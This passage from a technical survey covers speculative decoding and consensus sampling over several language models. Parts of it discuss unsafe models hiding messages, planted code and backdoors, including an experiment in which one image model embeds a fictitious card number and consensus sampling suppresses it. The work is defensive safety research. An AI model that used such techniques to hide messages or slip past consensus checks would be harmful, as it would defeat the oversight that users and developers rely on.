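A check that doesn't use d avoids this problem. *ReAnchor* (2026), a method for drafting whole blocks of text at once, draws a token from the target at each position and keeps the draft as long as the two match. At the first mismatch, it uses the target's token instead. Every token in the output is therefore a draw from r, whatever the supplier claims. In the running example, however, a proposal actually drawn from d would match only 26% of the time, whereas the standard test would accept it 80% of the time.

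A deadline can also bias the output. If the student drafts badly on one subject, answers on that subject take longer, and more of them miss the deadline. The proof doesn't rule out this bias, because it covers only texts that the program is allowed to finish.

### A student that is not a member

The correctness theorem for combined targets comes from Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation*, the published version of *Speculative Ensemble*. They consider two models, one of which proposes tokens from its distribution q. The target is r = E(q, p), where p is the other model's distribution and E is any rule for combining the two. They use r as the target probability in both the acceptance test and the residual distribution, and prove that the output follows r.

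In their theorem, the proposer is a member of the ensemble, so the target depends on it, but the proof doesn't use this dependence. The proof adds the accepted share, min(q, r), to the replaced share, max(0, r − q). The sum is r for any two distributions, even if one was calculated from the other. Replacing q with d therefore proves the result for a separate student. The proof also holds for any number of members, because the members' k distributions enter the algebra only through r.

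The proof holds for any proposer, but the choice affects whether the program can draw an extra token right after the draft. When one of two members proposes and the other checks, the check also produces a distribution at the position after the draft. That distribution comes from the checking model alone, because the proposing model hasn't yet read its own last token. Fu and colleagues therefore can't add a token from it directly to the text, so they use that token as the first proposal of the next round, in which the two models exchange roles. In their version for more models, a token also has to wait until all the members have scored it. With a separate student, all k members read the whole draft, so the combined distribution r is available at the extra position and the program can draw from it immediately.

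If the proposer is one of the models in a weighted average and has weight λ, the combined distribution r is at least λ times the proposer's own distribution for every token, so each proposal is accepted with probability at least λ. A separate student has no such minimum, and its acceptance rate depends entirely on how well it has learned the combination.

### Why no other test accepts more often

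For a single position, the standard acceptance test is the best possible, so a different test cannot make up for a mediocre student.

Any exact test produces a pair of tokens, the student's proposal and the token that enters the text. The proposal follows d and the output follows r. Probability theory calls such a joint arrangement of two distributions a coupling. The proposal survives when the two tokens are the same. For a particular token x, the event that both are x can't be more probable than the event that the proposal is x, which has probability d(x). It also can't be more probable than the event that the output is x, which has probability r(x). So it has at most the probability min(d(x), r(x)), and the total over all tokens is at most

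Σ min(d, r) = 1 − TV(d, r).

The standard test reaches this limit for every token, which makes it a maximal coupling. Wei and colleagues include this proof, and *Speculative Decoding via Exponential Races* (Kobus and Gündüz, 2025) also describes the standard test as optimal among those that examine a single draft one token at a time. In the example with the average, the student proposes A 40% of the time, but A may make up only 30% of the output. Any exact test must therefore replace A in at least 10 of every 100 proposals. The same is true of C, so the test must replace at least 20 of every 100 proposals in total.

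Other acceptance tests are also exact but accept fewer tokens. Ordinary rejection sampling, which Leviathan and colleagues discuss for comparison, divides every ratio r(x)/d(x) by the largest one, which is 3 for the average. It therefore accepts an A with probability 0.25 instead of 0.75. The accepted tokens alone follow r, so after a rejection the program can draw from r and needs no residual distribution.

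Kobus and Gündüz propose a test based on a race between tokens. The program draws a random waiting time from an exponential distribution for every token in the vocabulary, divides it by the student's probability for that token, and proposes the token with the smallest result. To check the proposal, it divides the same waiting times by the tokens' probabilities under r and outputs the token with the smallest result. The proposal follows d and the output follows r, but they usually agree when d is close to r because both use the same waiting times. The output depends only on r and the waiting times, so replacing the student would not change the text if the waiting times at each position stayed fixed.

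The table gives the probability that a proposal from the example's student passes each test. The values for the race come from each token's probability of winning under both distributions.

| Test | Average as target | Normalised consensus as target |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: accept or resample | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Exponential race | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Rejection sampling, one attempt | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Independent draw and match | 0.26 | 0.28 |

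The race comes close to the optimum here, and Kobus and Gündüz report that it matches the standard test's overall performance in their experiments. At a single position, only changing d can get past the limit. Sharma (2026) does this in *TVP* by training the proposing model on losses derived from the acceptance probability.

### Testing several tokens together

The limit applies to each position in a draft separately. *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues, 2024) shows that testing the draft's tokens jointly can keep more of them.

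Suppose the student drafts A and then D, with the average as the target and the same distributions at both positions. The student produces this pair with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, but the pair should appear with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Since the student proposes the pair too rarely, it never needs to be rejected. The standard test still rejects A a quarter of the time, which also discards D.

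Block verification carries a running value b through the draft. It starts at 1, and each token x updates it:

new b = min(1, old b × r(x)/d(x)).

For A followed by D, b falls to 0.75 and then rises to 1, because 0.75 × 3 is more than 1 and b is capped at 1. The value of b after the last token is the probability of keeping the entire draft, so this pair is always kept.

If the whole draft fails, the program tries shorter beginnings of it and keeps the longest one that passes. A beginning with value b passes with probability S/(S + 1 − b), where S is the sum of max(0, b·r(x) − d(x)) over all tokens x at the next position. The program then draws the next token from the distribution proportional to max(0, b·r(x) − d(x)). If the draft has only one token, this procedure reduces to the standard test.

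For the draft A A, b falls to 0.75 and then to 0.5625. The program keeps both tokens with probability 0.5625. If it doesn't keep both, S is 0.125, so it keeps only the first A with probability 0.125/(0.125 + 0.25) = 1/3 and adds a D after it. Averaged over all possible second tokens, a drafted first A is kept 75% of the time, exactly as under the standard test.

This must be true because the coupling limit still applies to the first position. Over all drafts, both tests accept the first token 80% of the time. The standard test accepts the second token 64% of the time and block verification accepts it 66%, so the average number of accepted tokens rises only from 1.44 to 1.46.

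In Sun and colleagues' example, the models disagree more. The vocabulary has two tokens, and the target gives them probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 while the student gives them 2/3 and 1/3. With drafts of two tokens, the standard test accepts 10/9 tokens on average and block verification accepts 11/9. A test that used the probabilities of all four possible pairs could accept 12/9. It would sometimes have to replace both tokens of a draft at once, which requires the target's distribution after a first token that the student didn't draft. That distribution isn't available, because the target has scored only the sequence the student drafted.

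Sun and colleagues use a general criterion to prove that such a joint test is exact. After one round, the target alone samples whichever of the γ + 1 positions are still empty. The test preserves the distribution of complete texts if and only if the resulting block always has the target's own joint distribution, and block verification meets this criterion. *Trees from Marginals* (2026) describes block verification as a search for the best coupling between distributions over sequences, which is the idea of maximal coupling applied to sequences instead of tokens.

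Sun and colleagues also prove that no exact test yields more tokens on average than theirs over a given number of rounds, provided that the test fits into the usual loop without changing how later rounds work. *Greedy Multi-Path Block Verification for Faster Decoding in Speculative Sampling* (2026) states the condition differently, limiting the claim to tests that use only the probabilities along the drafted path. The condition about later rounds matters because Sun and colleagues also found a greedy variant that accepts more tokens in a single round but constrains the next one. In their experiments, this variant did worse overall.

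The gain is modest in practice. Sun and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets, using versions of Google's PaLM 2 as both target and proposer. With drafts of eight tokens, the average number of tokens per pass of the target rose from 3.41 to 3.70, and the speed-up over ordinary generation rose from 2.30 to 2.45 times. The gain was larger with longer drafts and with the better of the two proposers. All of these targets were single models, but the proof requires only that the target provide next-token distributions, so it also covers a target that combines its members' predictions at each token. The test needs no more information from the members than the standard test does. The savings with several members have not been measured.

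## Samplers that may abstain and guarantees on whole outputs

A token-by-token check can't reach the consensus target, which is defined over whole outputs, so consensus sampling tests an output once, after it is complete, and may decline to answer.

### The consensus sampling algorithm

The user chooses s, the number of members assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt has two steps:

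1. The program picks one of the k members at random, and that member generates a complete output y.
2. Every member computes its probability for y. The program returns y with probability g(y)/m(y), where g(y) is the average of the s lowest probabilities and m(y) is the average of all k.

If all R attempts fail, the program abstains, which the formulas write as ⊥.

The ratio never exceeds 1, because the average of the s lowest values can't exceed the average of all k. The sampler always accepts an output to which every member assigns the same probability, and rarely accepts one to which a single member assigns a much higher probability than the others do.

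In the running example, suppose that each of the four tokens is a complete output and that s = 2. Then m = (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3) and g = (0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), so A and B pass two thirds of the time, C always passes, and D passes one third of the time.

A single attempt returns y with probability m(y) × g(y)/m(y) = g(y). These values sum to Z, the consensus mass, so an attempt fails with probability 1 − Z. Since all attempts follow the same rule independently, the output law is

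q(⊥) = (1 − Z)^R and q(y) = [1 − (1 − Z)^R] × g(y)/Z.

R therefore affects how often the program answers, but it does not affect the relative frequencies of the answers. With Z = 0.6, the example gives:

| Attempts R | Abstains | A and B, each | C and D, each | Guaranteed limit for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.325 | 0.162 | 0.4 |
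| Unlimited | 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 | none from R |

### R-robustness

The last column comes from a property that Kalai and colleagues call R-robustness. A sampler is R-robust if, for every set U of outputs, its probability of producing an output in U is at most R times the average of the s lowest such probabilities among the member models. For example, U could be all programs with a planted vulnerability. The bound holds even if nobody knows which outputs belong to U.

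The proof takes two steps. First, the chance that at least one of R attempts succeeds is at most R times the chance that a single attempt does, so 1 − (1 − Z)^R ≤ RZ. Putting this into the output law gives

q(U) ≤ R × (sum of g(y) over all y in U).

Second, that sum is at most the average of the s lowest totals. The sum uses the s lowest probabilities for each output, which may come from different members for different outputs. The average of totals must use the same s members for every output in U, so it cannot be smaller. In the example, the members give the set {A, D} totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The two lowest average 0.5, while g(A) + g(D) is 0.3.

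If s of the k members are safe and produce unsafe outputs with average probability ε, the sampler produces them with probability at most εR, whatever the other members do. This holds for every prompt, even if the safe members are a minority. The factor of R is harmless only if ε is very small. In a 2025 talk on the method he developed with colleagues, Adam Kalai guessed that users can jailbreak current models (trick them into breaking their rules) perhaps 5% of the time, and said that a guarantee of ten times such a rate is of little use. He expects the method to be useful against hidden messages and planted code, which a well-behaved model should almost never produce. It also helps against backdoors, because an attacker has to plant the same trigger in more than k − s members.

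R-robustness also limits how much information unsafe members can leak through a reply. Kalai and colleagues show that these members have no more influence than someone who looks at R outputs drawn from the safe members and then either picks one or abstains. A choice among these R + 1 options carries at most log2(R + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits for R = 4. The limit applies to each reply, so leaks can add up over many replies.

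Kalai and colleagues also prove that the algorithm is Pareto-optimal, meaning that for given members, no other sampler can abstain less often without a higher risk factor, or have a lower risk factor without abstaining more often. The actual factor is [1 − (1 − Z)^R]/Z, which never exceeds either R or 1/Z. In the example, it stays below 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 however many attempts the user allows.

### Overlap decides how often it abstains

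The safety guarantee holds even if the members have no outputs in common, but then Z is zero and the program always abstains. The program can answer only if the safe members' outputs overlap, and Kalai and colleagues prove a limit on how often it abstains when more than half of the members are safe.

The case of three members, two of them safe, shows how the proof works. For any output, at least one of the two lowest probabilities comes from a safe member, so the second-lowest probability is at least as high as the lower of the two safe ones. The average g(y) is at least half of that second-lowest value. Summing over all outputs shows that Z is at least half the safe members' overlap. An overlap of 0.2 therefore gives Z ≥ 0.1 and an abstention rate of at most 0.9^R. In the running example, the first two members overlap by 0.8, so the theorem gives Z ≥ 0.4, and the true value is 0.6.

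With s = 1, by contrast, one hostile member can make the program abstain every time by giving every sensible output a probability of zero, although the risk limit still holds.

The main obstacle is length, because Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap of ordinary language models may shrink exponentially as outputs get longer. Two models that differ slightly in how often they use a punctuation mark will differ at every place where it could appear, and these differences multiply. The overlap may shrink more slowly than this suggests, because a good model tends to continue the style of the text so far, whichever model started it. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap when the answer is yes or no, a chemical formula or the name of a fact's subject.

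They also suggest designing systems so that the output distributions overlap. Several large models could write short hints for one small model that is too weak to hide messages, and the small model would then write the answers. Each resulting distribution would stay close to the small model's own. They leave this to future work.

### A test with hidden messages in images

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm with Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images token by token, on 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources produced ordinary images. A third, given the same prompts, encoded a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each image as it generated it, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of its images. Picking a source at random would return an image containing the number a third of the time.

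With s = 2, consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials at any setting. The table gives the abstention rates with 95% confidence intervals. The "Predicted" column gives the rates that follow from the output law.

| Attempts R | Abstained | Interval | Predicted | Images with the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 20–56% | 50% | 0% (interval 0–12%) |
| 2 | 23% | 10–42% | 25% | 0% (interval 0–12%) |
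| 3 | 10% | 2–27% | 12.5% | 0% (interval 0–12%) |
| 4 | 0% | 0–12% | 6% | 0% (interval 0–12%) |

The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they give an ordinary image the same probability p. The third source gives probability 1 to its own image and 0 to all others. For an ordinary image, the two lowest probabilities are 0 and p, which average p/2, and the average of all three is 2p/3. The image passes with probability (p/2)/(2p/3) = 3/4. Since the program picks an ordinary source two thirds of the time, half of all attempts should succeed.

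The test confirms that the algorithm works as the theory predicts, but its safe sources overlap completely, so it doesn't show how often the method would abstain if the safe sources came from different developers. Its hostile source was also easy to catch, and Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. A hostile source could be harder to catch if it spread its probability over many images.

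A second experiment used strings of 64 random bits, in which the unsafe source fixed 1 to 16 bits to encode a secret. A one-bit secret appears in half of all random strings, so there was little to suppress. Longer secrets are rarer under the safe sources, and consensus sampling suppressed them more strongly.

### Copyright protection and the case s = 1

Consensus sampling grew out of work on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, asked how to stop a model from reproducing works in its training data. Their algorithm, CP-Δ, splits the data into two parts so that each protected work is in only one of them, and trains one model on each part. It then samples from the normalised minimum, min(q1(y), q2(y))/Z, where q1 and q2 are the two models' distributions over complete outputs. This distribution is the consensus target with s = 1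 and no option to abstain.

One of the two models was not trained on the work, so it can reproduce the work only by chance. The minimum of the two probabilities never exceeds that model's probability, so the combination reproduces the work at most 1/Z times as often as that model does. For two models, Z equals 1 − TV(q1, q2). Suppose each model outputs a different memorised text half the time and otherwise samples from a shared distribution that contains neither text. The minimum is then zero on both memorised texts, and only the shared distribution remains after rescaling.

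Vyas and colleagues call a model k-near access-free if, for every protected work, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as under a model trained without that work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) restates the definition and uses CP-Δ to show that any training method can yield a model that meets it. The definition differs from R-robustness mainly in that it compares the output with one model known to be safe for that work, while R-robustness allows for members that are hostile in unknown ways.

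Sampling from CP-Δ requires the sum over continuations, and *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) notes that this may make sampling computationally difficult for text models. Vyas and colleagues offer a second algorithm that tests finished outputs. It samples an output from any model p, such as one trained on all the data. If p gives the output more than 2^k times the probability that at least one safe model gives it, the algorithm rejects the output and samples again until one passes. A smoother variant accepts an output y with probability min(1, 2^k × min q(y)/p(y)), where min q(y) is the lowest probability that any safe model gives y.

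That smoother variant lets any model propose complete outputs for other models to check, so it is a direct predecessor of a student that drafts for a consensus target.

### Returning an answer after every rejection

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes eliminating abstention, which is inconvenient for users. Its algorithm, Reliable Consensus Sampling, runs the same R attempts but stores every rejected output. If all attempts fail, it shortlists up to s stored outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities and returns the one whose k − s highest member probabilities have the largest sum. This protects good answers from an unsafe member that could block them by assigning them very low probabilities.

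The risk limit now has a second term. For a set U of unsafe outputs, it is

R × (average risk of the safe members) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ(U),

where ρ(U) is the probability that the extra phase returns an output in U. Cui and colleagues argue that the second term becomes negligible as R grows, because Z is positive. But with Z = 0.001 and R = 5, the extra phase runs 99.5% of the time, and the guarantee says very little. Long outputs are exactly where Z is likely to be that small.

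The final choice also makes a harmful output more likely when an unsafe member gives it a very high probability. In the running example with R = 2, both attempts fail with probability 0.16. A rejected output is A, B or D with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The highest member probability is 0.7 for D and 0.5 for A and B, so the algorithm returns D whenever at least one of the two stored outputs is D, which happens in 75% of these cases. The total probability of D is 0.14 + 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.26, compared with 0.14 under consensus sampling and 0.3 under the plain average. With a single attempt, the algorithm returns the output even if it is rejected, so it samples from the plain average.

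In simulations by Cui and colleagues where fewer than half of the members were unsafe, safe members produced 83% of all results under their method and 20% under consensus sampling. Much of this difference arises because consensus sampling abstained 72% of the time and the researchers counted abstentions against it. Of the answers it did give, about 72% came from safe members. When the unsafe members colluded, that share fell to about 9%, while the new method kept 68%. The researchers simulated the unsafe members by altering the output distributions of real models. They measured which member produced an answer, which R-robustness does not guarantee, and not whether the answer was harmful.

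### A student that drafts complete outputs (own derivation)

In consensus sampling, a member must generate each candidate, which takes much longer than scoring a finished one. A student could save time by generating the candidates instead. The three results below are original, unpublished derivations, and nobody has tested them in an experiment.

The first exactly preserves the output distribution of one consensus attempt. The probability that the student assigns to a complete output y is d(y), the product of its token probabilities.

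1. The student drafts y, and all members score it. The program returns y with probability min(1, g(y)/d(y)).
2. If y fails, the program runs an ordinary consensus attempt, in which a random member generates the candidate.
3. If this attempt ends in abstention, the program abstains. If it produces an output y, the program returns it with probability max(0, 1 − d(y)/g(y)) and otherwise goes back to step 2.

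The proof follows the one for tokens, with abstention as one more possible result. Let β be the probability that the draft passes, which is the sum of min(d(y), g(y)) over all outputs. Accepted drafts produce each output y with probability min(d(y), g(y)), which is max(0, g(y) − d(y)) short of g(y). They never produce an abstention, so its whole probability, 1 − Z, is still missing. These shortfalls sum to (Z − β) + (1 − Z) = 1 − β, the probability that the draft is rejected. Each pass through steps 2 and 3 stops with y or with an abstention in proportion to these shortfalls, so the overall probability is g(y) for each output y and 1 − Z for abstention.

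On average, this does not reduce how much the members generate. The program enters the loop with probability 1 − β, and each pass stops with the same probability, so the loop takes 1/(1 − β) consensus attempts on average once entered. This averages to one attempt per round, the same as consensus sampling without a student. A better student makes rejections rarer, but each rejection then takes longer to resolve. The only exception is β = 1, where the student is perfect and the s lowest probabilities leave no chance of abstaining.

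In the running example, d is at least as large as g for every output, so β = 0.6. The student's draft passes 60% of the time, and then no member has to generate anything. In the other 40% of cases, the loop takes 2.5 attempts on average, all of them wasted because the only possible result is abstention. The program could skip the loop if it could verify that d ≥ g everywhere, but that would mean going through all possible outputs. The token-level check avoids this problem because the program can list the whole vocabulary and compute the residual distribution directly.

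The method changes how waiting time is distributed but not the average amount of generation. Most replies may come quickly while a few take very long, which could suit some users.

### Dropping the replacement step (own derivation)

The second derivation preserves the guarantee but not the exact output distribution. The student drafts a complete output y, the members score it without generating any text, and the program returns it with probability min(1, g(y)/d(y)). If the draft is rejected, the student drafts again, and after R rejections the program abstains.

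One round returns y with probability min(d(y), g(y)), which is at most g(y). Over R rounds, the probability of returning y is at most R × g(y). Summing over a set U gives the same inequality as before, so the sampler is R-robust, however well or badly the student imitates the members. An exact output distribution is therefore sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary.

The program abstains with probability (1 − β)^R. Since β is never larger than Z, it abstains at least as often as consensus sampling, which abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. In the running example β equals Z, so the student's version has the same abstention rate and output distribution as consensus sampling for every R.

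If a malicious student proposes D every time, each draft passes with probability 0.1. With R = 4, the program returns D with probability 1 − 0.9^4 = 0.34 and otherwise abstains. Consensus sampling would return D with probability 0.16. Both probabilities are within the guaranteed limit of 0.4, but the student has brought the program's risk close to it. A user who relies on the guarantee should therefore choose R as if the risk will reach the limit. As in the token-level check, the program must compute d itself. Rounding errors in the probabilities can also push the risk slightly above the limit, which a later section covers.

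Vyas and colleagues' smoother variant is the same test with s = 1 and k = 0, repeated until a sample passes. Its risk factor is one divided by the acceptance probability, which the user has to estimate. Stopping after R rounds replaces this unknown factor with R.

A student can save much more computation if the user accepts a larger risk factor from the start. Kalai and colleagues describe a version of their algorithm that multiplies the acceptance probability by a constant, 2^L, and caps the result at 1. The same change works for a student. If the program accepts with probability min(1, c × g(y)/d(y)), one round returns y with probability at most c × g(y), so R rounds are cR-robust.

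If a student has learned the normalised consensus distribution g/Z perfectly and c = 1/Z, every draft passes. A single draft then has the same output distribution as consensus sampling with unlimited attempts, and the same risk factor of 1/Z, whereas sampling from the members would take 1/Z attempts on average. With Z = 0.001, the student generates one draft where the members would generate a thousand outputs on average. The student in the running example is imperfect, but with c = 5/3 its drafts still pass 90% of the time.

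The saving is largest when Z is small, but two difficulties grow as Z shrinks. First, a risk factor of 1,000 is acceptable only if the safe members produce unsafe outputs in far fewer than one in a thousand replies. Second, the student has to learn a distribution from which the members can rarely produce an example.

### Token-by-token consensus over a long text (own derivation)

The other option is to apply the consensus rule at every token while the student drafts as usual. The check is then exact, but we still need to know what the token-level target guarantees for a complete output. The third derivation gives the answer for s = 1, where the target is the normalised minimum.

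At position t, let Zt be the sum of the lowest member probabilities over the vocabulary. The probability of a complete output is a product over its tokens, and each factor is the lowest member probability for that token divided by Zt. A product of minimums is never larger than the minimum of the products, so

r(y) ≤ min(p1(y), …, pk(y)) × 1/(Z1 × Z2 × … × ZT).

The guarantee therefore weakens by a factor of 1/Zt at every token. If Zt is 0.9 throughout, the total factor is 1/0.9^100, or about 38,000, after 100 tokens and about 1.4 billion after 200.

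Vyas and colleagues measured this loss in small language models. They trained two models on separate parts of a large collection of web text and combined them with the token-level minimum. The combination predicted text slightly better than either model alone. The average value of log2(1/Zt) was 0.228 bits per token for models with 350 million parameters and 0.508 bits for those with 125 million. If every token contributed the average amount, the factor after 100 tokens would be about 7 million for the larger pair and 2 × 10^15 for the smaller.

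They argue that this can still be enough to protect against copying. The larger models' distributions had an average entropy, a measure of unpredictability, of 3.2 bits per token. A model that has never seen a passage of 100 tokens would reproduce it with a probability of roughly 2^−322, and a loss of 23 bits raises that to about 2^−299. The argument depends on the unsafe output being long and specific. A planted flaw may take up only one line of a long program. The factor grows with every token of the program, but a safe model's probability of writing that line by accident doesn't fall as the rest of the program gets longer.

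With s above 1, even this limited guarantee fails, because averaging the members' next-token probabilities is not the same as averaging their probabilities for whole outputs. Suppose there are two members, s = 2, so that the consensus rule is the plain average, and the unsafe output consists of two tokens. The first member writes the first token with probability 1 but never follows it with the second. The second member never writes the first token, but if that token is already there, it adds the second with probability 1.

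Both members give the unsafe output probability zero. The token-level average gives each of the output's two tokens probability 1/2, so it produces the output with probability 1/4. No multiple of zero can bound that. Normalisation does not cause the failure, because Zt is 1 at both positions. The whole-output average avoids the problem by giving more weight to members that assigned the earlier text a higher probability, but no similar correction is available for the general consensus rule.

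### Abstention as an extra token

For s = 1, the program can stop the factor from growing by not rescaling the lowest member probabilities. Instead, it adds an abstention token to the vocabulary and gives it the missing probability, 1 − Zt. The probabilities then sum to 1, so the standard check applies without change. If the program draws the abstention token at any position, it discards the text and abstains.

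In the running example, the minimum gives each of the four tokens probability 0.1 and the abstention token the remaining 0.6. The student never proposes abstention. The sampler accepts its drafts of A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, and every rejection leads to abstention because that is the only token more probable under the target than under the student.

The probability of each complete output is now the product of its tokens' lowest member probabilities, so it never exceeds any member's probability for that output. The sampler is therefore 1-robust at any length, and R repetitions make it R-robust. But it finishes an answer only if it doesn't abstain at any token. If the probability of not abstaining, Zt, is 0.9 at each token, the sampler finishes a ten-token answer 35% of the time and a 100-token answer about once in 38,000 attempts. The average number of attempts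 needed for one answer equals the factor that previously multiplied the risk.

Testing complete outputs succeeds more often than testing each token, because a member's low probability for one token can be offset by a higher probability for another. With only the first two members of the running example, and the same distributions at a second position, the token-level version finishes both tokens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Testing complete outputs raises this to 0.76, the sum of the lower of the two members' probabilities for each of the 16 possible pairs. Part of the difference comes from the pair A B, because both members give it probability 0.15, but multiplying the lower probability at each position gives 0.09.

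## How often the student's tokens are accepted when it drifts

The token-level check keeps the output distribution exact however badly the student imitates the combination. Drift slows generation because more of the student's tokens fail the check and the members have to run more often to produce the same text. Theksize of the slowdown depends on the distance between the student's distribution d and the aggregate r in the contexts the student encounters in use.

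### From distance to acceptance

At a fixed context, the acceptance rate α is the sum of min(d(x), r(x)) over all tokens, as the proof of exactness showed. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them, so

α = Σ min(d, r) = ½ Σ (d + r) − ½ Σ |d − r| = 1 − TV(d, r).

The last step holds because d and r each sum to 1. In the running example, d = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the plain average is r = (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3), so the distance is 0.2 and α is 0.8.

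Distillation often minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, KL(r‖d) = Σ r(x) ln(r(x)/d(x)). Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects the two measures: TV is at most √(KL/2). Hence

α ≥ 1 − √(KL/2).

The inequality guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 0.9 when the divergence is 0.02, at least 0.5 when it is 0.5, and nothing when it is 2 or more. It holds for the KL divergence in either direction. In the example, KL(r‖d) is 0.174, which guarantees a rate of at least 0.71, and KL(d‖r) is 0.144, which guarantees at least 0.73. The true rate is 0.8.

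Acceptance can be high even when the divergence is large. Suppose r gives some rare token a probability of 0.001, and the student gives it zero but keeps all the other tokens in the same proportions as r. KL(r‖d) is then infinite, but the student's proposals are still accepted 99.9% of the time.

The guarantee also holds on average, because the average of several numbers' square roots is never more than the square root of their average. If the mean divergence over a set of contexts is 0.02, the mean acceptance rate over that set is at least 0.9, but it may be lower on other contexts.

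### Where the mismatch comes from

The student still differs somewhat from the target even on its training prompts, because a small network can't reproduce everything that larger ones compute. In *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters to draft translations for the 9-billion-parameter version. Acceptance rose with the size of the draft model in every language they tested. Sharma adds that a student with limited capacity has to trade errors at one position of a draft against errors at another.

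Unfamiliar prompts cause a mismatch because the student wasn't trained to match r in those contexts, even though the members and the rule haven't changed. Replacing or reweighting a member changes r even on familiar prompts, while the student's distribution stays the same.

The sampling temperature can change both distributions at once. Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, giving the most likely tokens more weight, and T = 0 always selects the most likely token. Sharpening can enlarge a disagreement between the student and the average. At T = 0.5, the running example's student becomes (0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03) and the average becomes (0.32, 0.32, 0.04, 0.32). Acceptance falls from 0.80 to 0.69, because the student proposes D even more rarely while r gives it slightly more probability. Sharpening only the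 average gives an acceptance of 0.76, so a student at the same temperature as its target is not always the best proposer.

Fu and colleagues measured the speed-up for a target that combined two Llama models. They subtracted 0.1 times the logits of a model with 1 billion parameters from those of a model with 8 billion, and the smaller model was also the proposer. On four tasks, generation was 1.52 to 2.04 times as fast as with the same combination without speculative sampling at temperature 0, but only 1.07 to 1.55 times as fast at temperature 1. With an older pair, whose proposer had 68 million parameters, the higher temperature reduced the speed-up on two tasks and increased it on the other two. A higher temperature usually lowers acceptance, but it may not do so for a particular student.

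### Replacing one member (own derivation)

The bounds below are original derivations, and no experiment has tested them. Suppose a newer version replaces one member and nobody retrains the student. Let r be the old aggregate and r′ the new one. By the triangle inequality, the student's distance to r′ differs from its distance to r by at most TV(r, r′), so its acceptance rate also changes by at most that amount. The remaining step is to bound TV(r, r′).

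For a uniform average this takes one line. The difference between r and r′ is the difference between the old and the new member divided by k, so

|α − α′| ≤ TV(old, new)/k.

Replacing one of ten members changes acceptance by at most 0.1, even if the new member has no tokens in common with the old one. Changing the weights instead shifts acceptance by at most the total variation distance between the old and new weights.

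The normalised consensus rule needs more care because of the division by Z, the sum of the scores. If the new member gives a token less probability than the old one did, the average of the s lowest probabilities falls by at most that loss divided by s. Over the whole vocabulary, the losses add up to TV(old, new), so the scores lose at most TV(old, new)/s in total. Now suppose the old sum Z is at least as large as the new sum Z′. Dividing the new scores by Z′ instead of Z can only raise them, so the total loss from r to r′ is at most TV(old, new)/(sZ). That loss is TV(r, r′) itself, since both distributions sum to 1. If Z′ is the larger sum, the same argument works with old and new exchanged. In both cases

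|α − α′| ≤ TV(old, new)/(s × max(Z, Z′)).

Bounding the change in the scores and the change in their sum separately gives a limit twice as large. When s = k, the sums are 1 and the formula reduces to the one for the average.

In the running example, let p3 change from (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), a distance of 0.6. The student stays the same.

| Target | Old r | New r | α before | α after | Largest possible change |
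|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Consensus, s = 2 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125) | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.375 |

Under the average, replacing p3 raises the acceptance rate because the student had proposed D too rarely, and the new p3 removes most of the target's probability on D. Under the consensus rule, the same replacement lowers the acceptance rate because the student was already close to the target, which then moved toward A.

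When the members agree little, the consensus target is far more sensitive to changes in any one of them. For example, two members might assign two tokens the probabilities (0.01, 0.99) and (0.99, 0.01). The minimum scores both tokens 0.01, so Z is 0.02 and the normalised target is (0.5, 0.5). If the second member shifts to (1, 0), a distance of 0.01, the scores become 0.01 and 0 and the target becomes (1, 0). The acceptance rate of a student that matched the old target drops from 1 to 0.5, the largest change that the bound allows. The normalised product changes by the same amount. Under the plain average, the same student would lose only 0.005.

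This sensitivity comes from rescaling. If the program instead assigns the missing probability to an abstention token, the factor max(Z, Z′) disappears from the bound. A student that never proposes abstention then has a stable but very low acceptance rate, because the rate can't exceed Z, which is 2% here.

### A guaranteed minimum for members

When one member of a weighted average proposes the tokens, its acceptance rate is at least its weight λ, because the average gives each token at least λ times the probability that the member gives it. Fu and colleagues prove this for two models and add that the rate equals λ only if the two distributions have no token in common. In the running example, each member has a weight of one third, and the acceptance rates are 0.8 for p1 and p2 and 0.6 for p3.

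The minimum acceptance rate holds only if the combining rule is an average. In the two-token example above, the first member gives the surviving token a probability of 0.01, so if the rule took the minimum of the members' probabilities instead, only 1% of that member's proposals would be accepted after the shift. Contrastive decoding deliberately pushes the target away from the proposer by subtracting the proposer's logits. When Fu and colleagues subtracted a larger multiple of those logits, the speed-up shrank.

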